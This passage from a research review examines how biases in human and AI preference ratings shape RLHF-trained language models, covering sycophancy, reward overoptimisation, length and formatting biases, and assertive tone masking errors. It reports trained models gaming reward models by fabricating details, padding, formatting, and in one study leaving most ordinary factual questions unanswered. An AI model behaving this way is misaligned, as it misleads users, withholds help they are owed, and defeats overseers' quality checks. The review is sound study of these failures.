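| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, so a 60% preference is a realistic tilt. But the answers in each pair also differed in other ways, and the user was often right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap between the "more" and "less" columns was about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and preferring agreement in those cases is not a bias.

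The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The tilt evidently depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is partly because raters who share a user's misconception tend to prefer answers that confirm it. They conjecture that the tilt is therefore larger when people judge answers to their own prompts.

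Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how much training enlarges a tilt, using AI judges in place of human raters. They selected values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, and trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised them. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played those values down. This effect is modest compared with the near-disappearance of hedges in the worked example, but the size of the tilt and the optimisation pressure may have been quite different.

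Amplification does not explain all sycophancy either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models, from newly pretrained ones to finished assistants. Even before any training on preferences, the models' answers shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The pretrained models seldom abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every later version did so more often. Later training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimisation, so this finding alone does not show that raters' choices caused the increase.

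### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

Optimisation can go wrong either because the ratings are tilted or because the reward model fails to predict what raters would choose. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wrote the classic study of the second problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

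They fitted simple curves to the gold score, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger b means further optimisation does more damage, and b was smaller for larger reward models. The best-of-N curve, fitted to results up to N = 1,000, also predicted results up to N = 60,000. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

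Longer answers can raise the proxy score without raising the gold score. Length may improve answers within the range that raters saw, and the reward model may keep rewarding it at lengths where it no longer helps. Alternatively, informative answers may tend to be long, in which case padding an answer adds length but no information. Random error can also raise the proxy score without raising the gold score. If half the variation in the proxy score is random, and both the random and real parts follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in that score is real.

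Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out rater error, since the gold model's choices were correct by definition. This limits what the experiment can show about judgement biases. If people prefer confident mistakes, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score those mistakes highly, and ratings can keep rising while accuracy falls.

Researchers have since found overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

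*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the KL penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. A policy can then raise its average reward without limit by occasionally producing wildly overrated answers, while staying close to the base policy. Capping the reward prevents this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on a different measure of distance, which limits the influence of such answers.

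How hard developers can safely optimise depends on how much data they have. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the permitted KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That 500-fold increase raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%, so collecting more comparisons soon adds little, even when the labels are unbiased.

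True quality does not always fall as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with policies and proxy reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

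Wang and colleagues' policies also learned different habits from different reward models. The researchers asked them about studies, laws and novels that do not exist. A reward model built on the language model Qwen scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained with it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% for the two starting models. A reward model built on Llama rewarded displays of diligence. The two policies trained with it fabricated much less, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically telling the user how to look up the answer.

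Sycophancy hardly changed. Both proxies gave about the same score to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that did not, so there was almost no tilt to enlarge. Shapira and colleagues' analysis predicts this result, although they tested the tilt's direction with best-of-N sampling, while Wang and colleagues trained their policies with reinforcement learning.

The two proxies differ even though both learned from the same pool of comparisons (the Qwen proxy needed fewer of them to reach the same accuracy). A tilt can therefore arise in the reward model itself, so finding one there does not prove that the raters share it.

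## Copied sentences, long answers and heavy formatting

One of the first language models trained on human comparisons learned mostly to copy its source text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of each text. After training on about 60,000 such choices for each kind of text, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

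Raters had instructions to penalise information that did not appear in the source, but none about copying. A copied sentence is usually true to the source, and a rater can confirm this by finding it there. A paraphrase takes longer to check, because the rater has to work out whether it means the same thing. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked mainly for copying, which let them work quickly.

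Copying was a good sign of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and found that 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries made only supported statements. For models trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. After RLHF, those imitating models copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries were accurate.

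But the raters were supposed to judge whether a summary was useful as well as accurate. They preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the trained model's summaries. On Reddit posts, a rater and a researcher picked the same summary out of four less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The raters seem to have given too much weight to accuracy, which they could check fastest.

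### Closer supervision of the raters

Many of the same researchers tried again a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, led by Nisan Stiennon. In the first project, the model had trained on ratings as they came in, so a careless rater's choices could affect it before anyone noticed. This time the team collected ratings in large batches. New raters completed paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, gave them regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest.

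Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. On comparisons that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The new models did not become copiers. By a measure based on pairs of adjacent words, 46% of the larger model's summary text followed the original post, compared with 49% before RLHF. Better supervision can't fully explain this, because these models started by imitating human summaries, and Ziegler's models that started the same way had also copied much less. The raters' judgments of copied text are more informative. Ziegler's raters had preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copied summaries did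 poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' raters. The reversal is large, even though the two projects selected somewhat different posts.

Length remained a possible cue. The researchers limited summaries to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and within that limit their models learned to write longer summaries than people had. To estimate how much this helped, they fitted a model of the following form to the raters' choices:

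log-odds of preferring A to B = q_A − q_B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

Here q_A and q_B stand for the quality of the two systems that wrote the summaries, and c measures how strongly raters favour length. If c were 1 and the two systems were equally good, a summary 20% longer than the other would win about 55% of the time. Removing the last term gives an estimate of how the systems would compare at equal lengths.

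With trained raters and a tight length limit, differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only by imitation. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

### How much of the reward came from length

Models that answer questions have more room to write at length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three public datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human raters' comparisons of answers to general questions. The Stack Exchange data ranks technical answers by users' upvotes. The synthetic RLCD data contains pairs of answers written by a language model, with hidden instructions that made one answer in each pair worse.

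| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

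Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by grouping answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bin before and after training. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0 on average and answers of about 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. A model that moves from the shorter answers to the longer ones gains one point of reward, but the average within each bin stays the same. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from this shift to longer answers.

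The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length, so the researchers repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of it. On Stack Exchange, the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length, which may be why other features mattered more there.

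This method measures the source of the reward rather than of any real improvement. If longer answers are more informative, the method also counts the gain in information as a gain from length.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals the target L. With targets between 120 and 250 tokens, training on this reward produced nearly the same win rates as training on the learned rewards.

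The judges did not simply prefer longer answers. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these beat ordinary answers only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though they were longer on average than those of the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-trained models' win rates fell to 53% and 51% on those two datasets.

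The judges were language models standing in for people, so the experiment doesn't show that human readers would have liked the results equally well. It is still evidence against the learned reward models. They were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, but using them to train a language model gave no clear advantage over using a rule that didn't measure content.

In the first row of the table, only the lowest figure comes from raters comparing answers directly. The highest comes from the synthetic data, where no person made a choice. Later work, such as *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), nonetheless often cites the row as evidence that open preference datasets favour the longer answer 56–63% of the time.

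The size of the tilt was also a poor guide to how much a reward model relied on length. WebGPT had the weakest tilt, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score among answers to the same question (0.72, against 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD). That model predicted raters' choices correctly only 61.5% of the time. It gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. When the reasons for raters' choices are hard to learn, an easily measured feature can dominate the scores even if it explains only a few of the choices.

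### Bold text and bullet points

Formatting may be even easier for a model to exploit, since a model can turn a paragraph into a list without adding information. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena in *From Lists to Emojis*. Lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. These differences don't prove that voters liked the formatting itself, because better models may also format more.

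The researchers therefore tested how a reward model learns such a bias. They took comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed every answer that used the formatting being tested. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used the formatting, and always marked the formatted answer as the winner. The table gives the percentage of new test pairs in which the resulting reward model scored the formatted version higher.

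| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest amount of data tested, about 100 pairs at most, raised the preference for lists from almost nothing to more than 70%. These pairs were unusually effective because the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always preferred. Real raters are less consistent, and the answers they compare differ in many ways. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can create a format bias, but it doesn't measure how strong that bias is among people.

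Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model with both planted biases to select answers from a Llama model by best-of-N. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose modestly, from 43% to 52%, as did the share with lists, from 57% to 64%. If the reward had depended only on bold text, and each candidate had an independent 43% chance of containing it, best-of-8 would have returned bold text 99% of the time. Evidently, either other differences between the answers had a large effect on their scores, or the model formatted nearly all its answers to some prompts and none to others.

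Training had a much larger effect. The researchers started with a model that used bold text in only 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. Ordinary DPO on answers ranked by the biased reward model raised these rates to 4% and 45%. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers after each round of training and the reward model ranks them for the next round. Three rounds raised the rates to 27% and 56%, with about the same total number of prompts.

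Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because a model that keeps producing new answers has more chances to find what the reward model overrates. Their set-up also weakened the KL penalty. After each round, they replaced the base policy with the newly trained one, so the penalty covered only that round's change. Under the formula for the best policy, three complete rounds with the same reward would have the same effect as tripling β.

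A model can acquire the habit of using bold text without planted data. Another team had applied iterative DPO to the same starting model with a different reward model, and the resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

It is hard to tell how much the answers improved. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate of Zhang's iterative model rose from 10% to 33%. Its score rose from 77% to 81% on school mathematics and fell from 63.4% to 62.8% on programming. Training for conversation need not improve either skill, so these scores are compatible with better conversational answers. But GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.5% of the time, so some of the higher win rate may have come from formatting.

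### Raters' taste or the reward model's error

Better raters would remove a reward model's bias toward long, formatted answers only if the bias came from the ratings. A reward model can also give more weight to features the raters liked than the raters did.

Stiennon and colleagues found an early sign of exaggeration. They had people improve summaries with small edits and other people compare each edited summary with the original. When the edit made a summary longer, raters preferred the new version about 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher about as often. When the edit made it shorter, raters preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. The reward model's scores therefore undervalued improvements that removed words.

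Their smaller reward model usually gave summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories a higher score if someone added "What should I do?" to the end. Much of the training data came from people seeking advice, for whom the question would have made sense. Raters may have been right to reward it there, but the reward model wrongly rewarded it elsewhere too. The larger reward model usually avoided this mistake.

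Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and models more systematically. They used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs.

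How often reward models and people disagreed depended on the feature. Reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people in only about 15% of pairs that differed in list formatting, so people must have liked the lists in most cases too. For technical jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of pairs. On average across the five features, reward models tended to choose the response with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred the one with less (−0.12).

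A reward model would sometimes disagree with people even if it had learned their tendencies perfectly. Suppose each person independently picks the list version 60% of the time. The model's best prediction is then the list version for every pair, but a majority of three people will choose the other version in 35% of pairs. This random variation can make a reward model look more biased than its raters, but it can't explain why two correlations would have opposite signs.

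The training data partly explains this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. In pairs where only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Raters may have chosen many of the answers with jargon because an expert answer to a technical question needs technical terms. A reward model that learns to reward the terms themselves will also reward them where they add nothing. The same can happen with length.

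Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on the Skywork data and tested it on pairs of better and worse answers, each rewritten as a short text, a detailed text, and a detailed text with formatting. The model picked the better answer 71% of the time when the two styles matched, 88% when the better answer had the more elaborate style, and 42%, which is below chance, when the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

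Balancing the data does not always help. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the RLCD data until longer answers had no advantage, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On the WebGPT data, the same step removed the correlation, but the reward model then predicted raters' choices only 53% of the time. Before balancing, it had apparently learned little from those comparisons besides length.

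Language models used as judges also tend to favour length more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve AI judges. Ten of the twelve favoured the longer answer more often than the human annotators. Replacing human raters with AI feedback could therefore make this bias worse.

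The people in that study worked under better conditions than many raters do. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts when necessary, and wrote a reason for each of five judgements. The study therefore compared AI judges with careful people. Raters with three minutes per pair might have made judgements closer to those of the AI judges, but it did not test this.

### When a longer answer is a better one

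Raters often have good reason to prefer the longer of two answers. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries on separate qualities, the models trained on human feedback improved most on coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, and at that length a few extra words can add a fact the reader needs.

Their check on news summaries shows that what looks like bias can be sound judgement. As in Ziegler's study, raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length removed roughly four fifths of their lead. The researchers then read the raters' explanations for 20 cases where the opening sentences had won by a wide margin. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained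 information that was not in the article. They concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable.

Adjusting for length, as Chatbot Arena does in its rankings, or penalizing length in the reward can therefore remove credit for useful information as well as for padding. A fairer test keeps the answer's accuracy fixed and varies only how much text comes with it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a language model's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A taste for detail cannot explain this effect, because people were judging whether an answer was right rather than how much they liked it. They judged one answer at a time, so the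 study doesn't show how often they would have chosen a longer answer over a shorter one.

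## Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

A confident tone can make a wrong answer look right without making it longer. Hosking and colleagues first worked out what goes into a rater's overall score, then tested how much a confident tone keeps raters from noticing mistakes.

The researchers asked four language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions from specifications, and answer "how to" questions. They added human-written texts, for 900 outputs in all. One group of raters scored each output from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, factual errors, and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting information in the prompt.

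The researchers then fitted the scores to the errors:

score ≈ constant − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Each e records whether a kind of error is present, and each w is how much the score tends to fall when that error is present. The weights come from a lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The kinds that dropped out each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so there were too few examples to estimate how much raters minded them.

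A model trained on such scores would lose more reward by refusing than by giving a wrong answer. But the raters may have missed factual errors rather than considered them unimportant. Their instructions did not ask them to check facts. They earned £0.30 a pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them under 90 seconds.

The overall scores from raters who also marked errors followed the errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors first changes how people judge quality. That is plausible, but the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a general liking or dislike for an answer could also have influenced both.

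### First impressions

The misplaced answers used as an attention check made it possible to test this. An answer to a different prompt is irrelevant, but it should be about as factual as any other. Raters had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the misplaced answers.

Some raters may have misunderstood what counts as a factual error. If the prompt was about bicycle repair and the answer was a correct recipe, a rater might call the recipe factually incorrect because it doesn't answer the prompt. This doesn't explain their judgements of self-contradiction, since whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed an opinion of the whole answer, which influenced their judgement of each error.

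Psychologists call this a halo effect, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists it as a well-documented effect in human essay marking. In the misplaced answers, the effect did not extend to repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easier to see. Raters may rely on a general impression mainly when an error is hard to check.

AI raters can show a similar bias. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that telling a language model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

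### Changing the tone

In the main experiment, the researchers gave five models the hidden instructions on tone. For the assertive tone, the models had to answer as if they knew the topic very well, and for the cautious tone, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more instructions were to use complex, technical language or short words suited to a child. Together with a baseline that had no style instruction, the experiment produced 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended, although simpler answers also sounded less assertive.

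The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error. The researchers' figures come from the sample of answers they checked themselves.

| Instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Raters reported three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found twice as many in the assertive ones. Raters also marked inconsistency more often in cautious answers (8.5%) than in assertive ones (2.6%), while the researchers found it more often in assertive answers (19.3%) than in cautious ones (14.6%).

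Complex language did not have this effect. Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones. The researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex answers, but the difference was only four answers.

### Problems with the comparison

The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the case for a bias doesn't depend on that difference. If assertive and cautious answers were equally accurate, raters should have reported errors equally often in both. To justify the raters' marks, the cautious answers would have needed about three times as many errors as the assertive ones, and the researchers found no sign of that.

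The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and they could tell whether an answer was assertive or cautious by reading it. If they examined the assertive answers more suspiciously, they would have found more errors in them. Independent fact-checkers, or errors planted in advance, would have removed this doubt.

Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the cautious instruction raised them from 3.5% of answers to 24%. If the models refused mainly the harder prompts, the remaining cautious answers would have contained fewer errors for that reason alone. Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals did not significantly change their conclusions.

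Length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a rater can check a larger share of the claims in a short, cautious answer. Raters earned £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of answers, which at the median rate of pay covers less than three minutes to check both for seven kinds of error. They were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia but would have had little time to do so. So raters may have missed more errors in assertive answers partly because those answers contained more to check.

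The instruction to be cautious also changed the content of answers. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B, under this instruction, produced a disclaimer of limited knowledge and then explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater annoyed by that answer might mark it down for accuracy as well as relevance, as raters did with the misplaced answers.

The voting rule probably enlarged the gap. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four raters' marks by majority vote and counted a tie as half an error. The second experiment used a similar procedure. If each rater independently spotted an error 30% of the time, this rule would record about 22% of errors. If an assertive tone lowered that rate to 20%, the rule would record only about 10%. The figures in the table therefore overstate how often individual raters missed errors, and perhaps how much tone affected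 them.

### Whether RLHF made models more assertive

Answers that raters found more assertive or more complex tended to get higher quality scores (correlations of 0.68 and 0.53, respectively). If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF should increase it. But a good answer may sound assertive because it addresses the question directly, and the cautious instruction made some answers worse as well as more hesitant. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation does not show whether assertiveness affects quality scores or the reverse. It was also calculated from finished answers, so it does not measure the effect of training.

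To examine the effect of training, the researchers compared two models. At a given quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, learning from scores on its own new answers, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without that step. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality.

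The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Both had also learned from preferences, so neither shows what a model is like without that training.

Comparing the models at equal quality can also mislead. Raters marked 19.8% of Llama 2's answers as off topic or containing irrelevant material, against 3.2% of Command's. Such faults lower a model's quality score, so it looks more assertive than other models with the same score even if its tone is no different. Llama 2 was also not always bold. Without a style instruction, it answered the sloe gin question by warning that making the drink might be illegal and advising against it.

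Hosking and colleagues recommended comparing models built from the same base. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does this for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, following each from the base model through training to imitate example answers and then DPO. The Llama family also went through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. DPO and this reinforcement learning increased the volume of confident errors by up to 13.7 times.

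That result concerns the probability a model gives its answer, which can be high even when the wording is hesitant. Human raters alone can't explain it, because the automatic checks involve no human choices and an AI judge made the comparisons used for the Mistral family. The result therefore doesn't establish whether human comparisons make a model's wording more assertive than its accuracy warrants.

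### Later experiments on tone

A later experiment avoided several of these problems by planting the errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, explain moral judgements about pictured situations. They altered some of the explanations by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then varied the tone by swapping phrases such as "perhaps" and "without doubt", which changed the length by only 1.5 tokens on average. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

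People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The effect was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to spot.

Tone had no significant effect on whether people agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. A confident tone could still raise trust by making people miss errors, since those who missed an error rated their trust 1.13 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who noticed one. If missing the error caused that difference, a 6.5-percentage-point drop in detection would raise average trust by only about 0.07 points, too little for a study of this size to detect. Park and colleagues also asked about errors before trust, which may have made people more critical than raters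 who give only an overall preference.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of hedges while keeping the AI's actions the same. They showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model places it. One group saw the AI's original messages and accepted 78% of wrong moves. Another group saw messages that described the piece precisely and included a hedge on about half of the wrong moves. This group accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of correct ones.

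The description accounts for some of this improvement, but adding the hedges lowered people's average estimate of the chance that a move was correct from 67% to 56%. In another group, the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which on these moves was no better than chance at identifying mistakes. People still deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions. They had no easy way to tell a well-placed hedge from a badly placed one.

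Confidence markers also affect judgements of accuracy, though the effect can be small. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They rated answers marked as high-confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62, about a sixth of a standard deviation). Most of the markers were labels, percentages or symbols rather than changes in the answer's wording.

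These studies support the direction of Hosking and colleagues' result more than its size. None of them repeats the original design, in which people marked errors in pairs of ordinary answers. The five models in that study date from 2023, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. Raters may miss an even larger share of the remaining errors, but the 2023 percentages can't show this.

### Matching answers before raters compare them

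Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, suggested showing raters pairs of equally assertive answers. Raters could then no longer choose an answer for its assertive tone, so their comparisons should better reflect qualities such as accuracy. They did not test the proposal, but they developed two tools it would need.

One tool for studying assertiveness prompts GPT-4o to make explanations more or less assertive while keeping their length and all the supporting evidence. In a survey of 467 Americans, people recognised the intended differences in tone. A second tool is a version of GPT-4o trained to score assertiveness. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings overall, but only 0.04 among the least assertive explanations. It can therefore distinguish assertive answers from timid ones, but would be of little use for matching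 two timid answers on assertiveness.

Stiennon and colleagues' formula for length also works for tone if q is an answer's quality, a its assertiveness and c the weight the rater gives to assertiveness:

log-odds of preferring A to B = q_A − q_B + c × (a_A − a_B)

When the two answers are equally assertive, the last term is zero, so the comparison contains no information about c. Matching therefore stops raters from teaching the reward model that an assertive tone is good, but it doesn't teach the model that tone is irrelevant. A reward model trained only on matched pairs could still favour assertive answers because of its earlier training.

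Raters would also keep missing errors if both answers sounded confident. Park and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, which suggests matching answers in a neutral or hedged tone.

Matching answers by tone has another drawback when tone conveys useful information. In Ghafouri and colleagues' main test, the assertiveness of the model's explanations correlated with its certainty at only 0.3, so removing differences in tone would lose little information. Developers who want a model to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong would still need another way to teach this, because raters who see only matched pairs never get to choose the answer whose confidence is justified.

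## The penalty on hedged answers

A model can learn from comparisons to admit doubt only if raters sometimes choose answers that do so. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The researchers had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty.

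The gaps are small. About 47% of the texts with a hedge won their comparison, as did 48% of those with a strengthener, against 50% of all texts, since each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than hedged texts and 9% more often than texts with a strengthener. Texts with a strengthener won 8% more often than hedged ones. These three results don't fit on a single scale, because hedged texts and texts with a strengthener lost equally often to plain texts and so should have been evenly matched. Chance or other differences between the texts probably affected the results.

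The datasets also don't control for quality. People and models often hedge when they are likely to be wrong, so raters who notice errors will reject many hedged texts even if they don't dislike hedging. Zhou and colleagues treat all four datasets as records of human choices, but one is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that a language model wrote at least some of the texts, and perhaps that no person chose between them. The published rates pool the four datasets, so some of the gap may not come from human raters.

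Even a preference this small could matter after optimisation. If "9% more often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons and hedged texts 45.5%, the Bradley–Terry model gives plain texts a reward advantage of 0.18. Optimising with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 (a β of 10 in the formula for the best policy) would then reduce a base policy's hedging from 30% of answers to about 7%.

### The reward model trained on these datasets

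Zhou and colleagues next tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the same four datasets. They used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the datasets show.

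The replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", and did not name a city. Few raters are likely to have compared such fragments, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later gave the same reward model full answers to factual and mathematical questions. The model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the question set. It still favoured plain statements, but much less consistently than Zhou and colleagues' averages suggest.

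### Whether RLHF makes wording more confident

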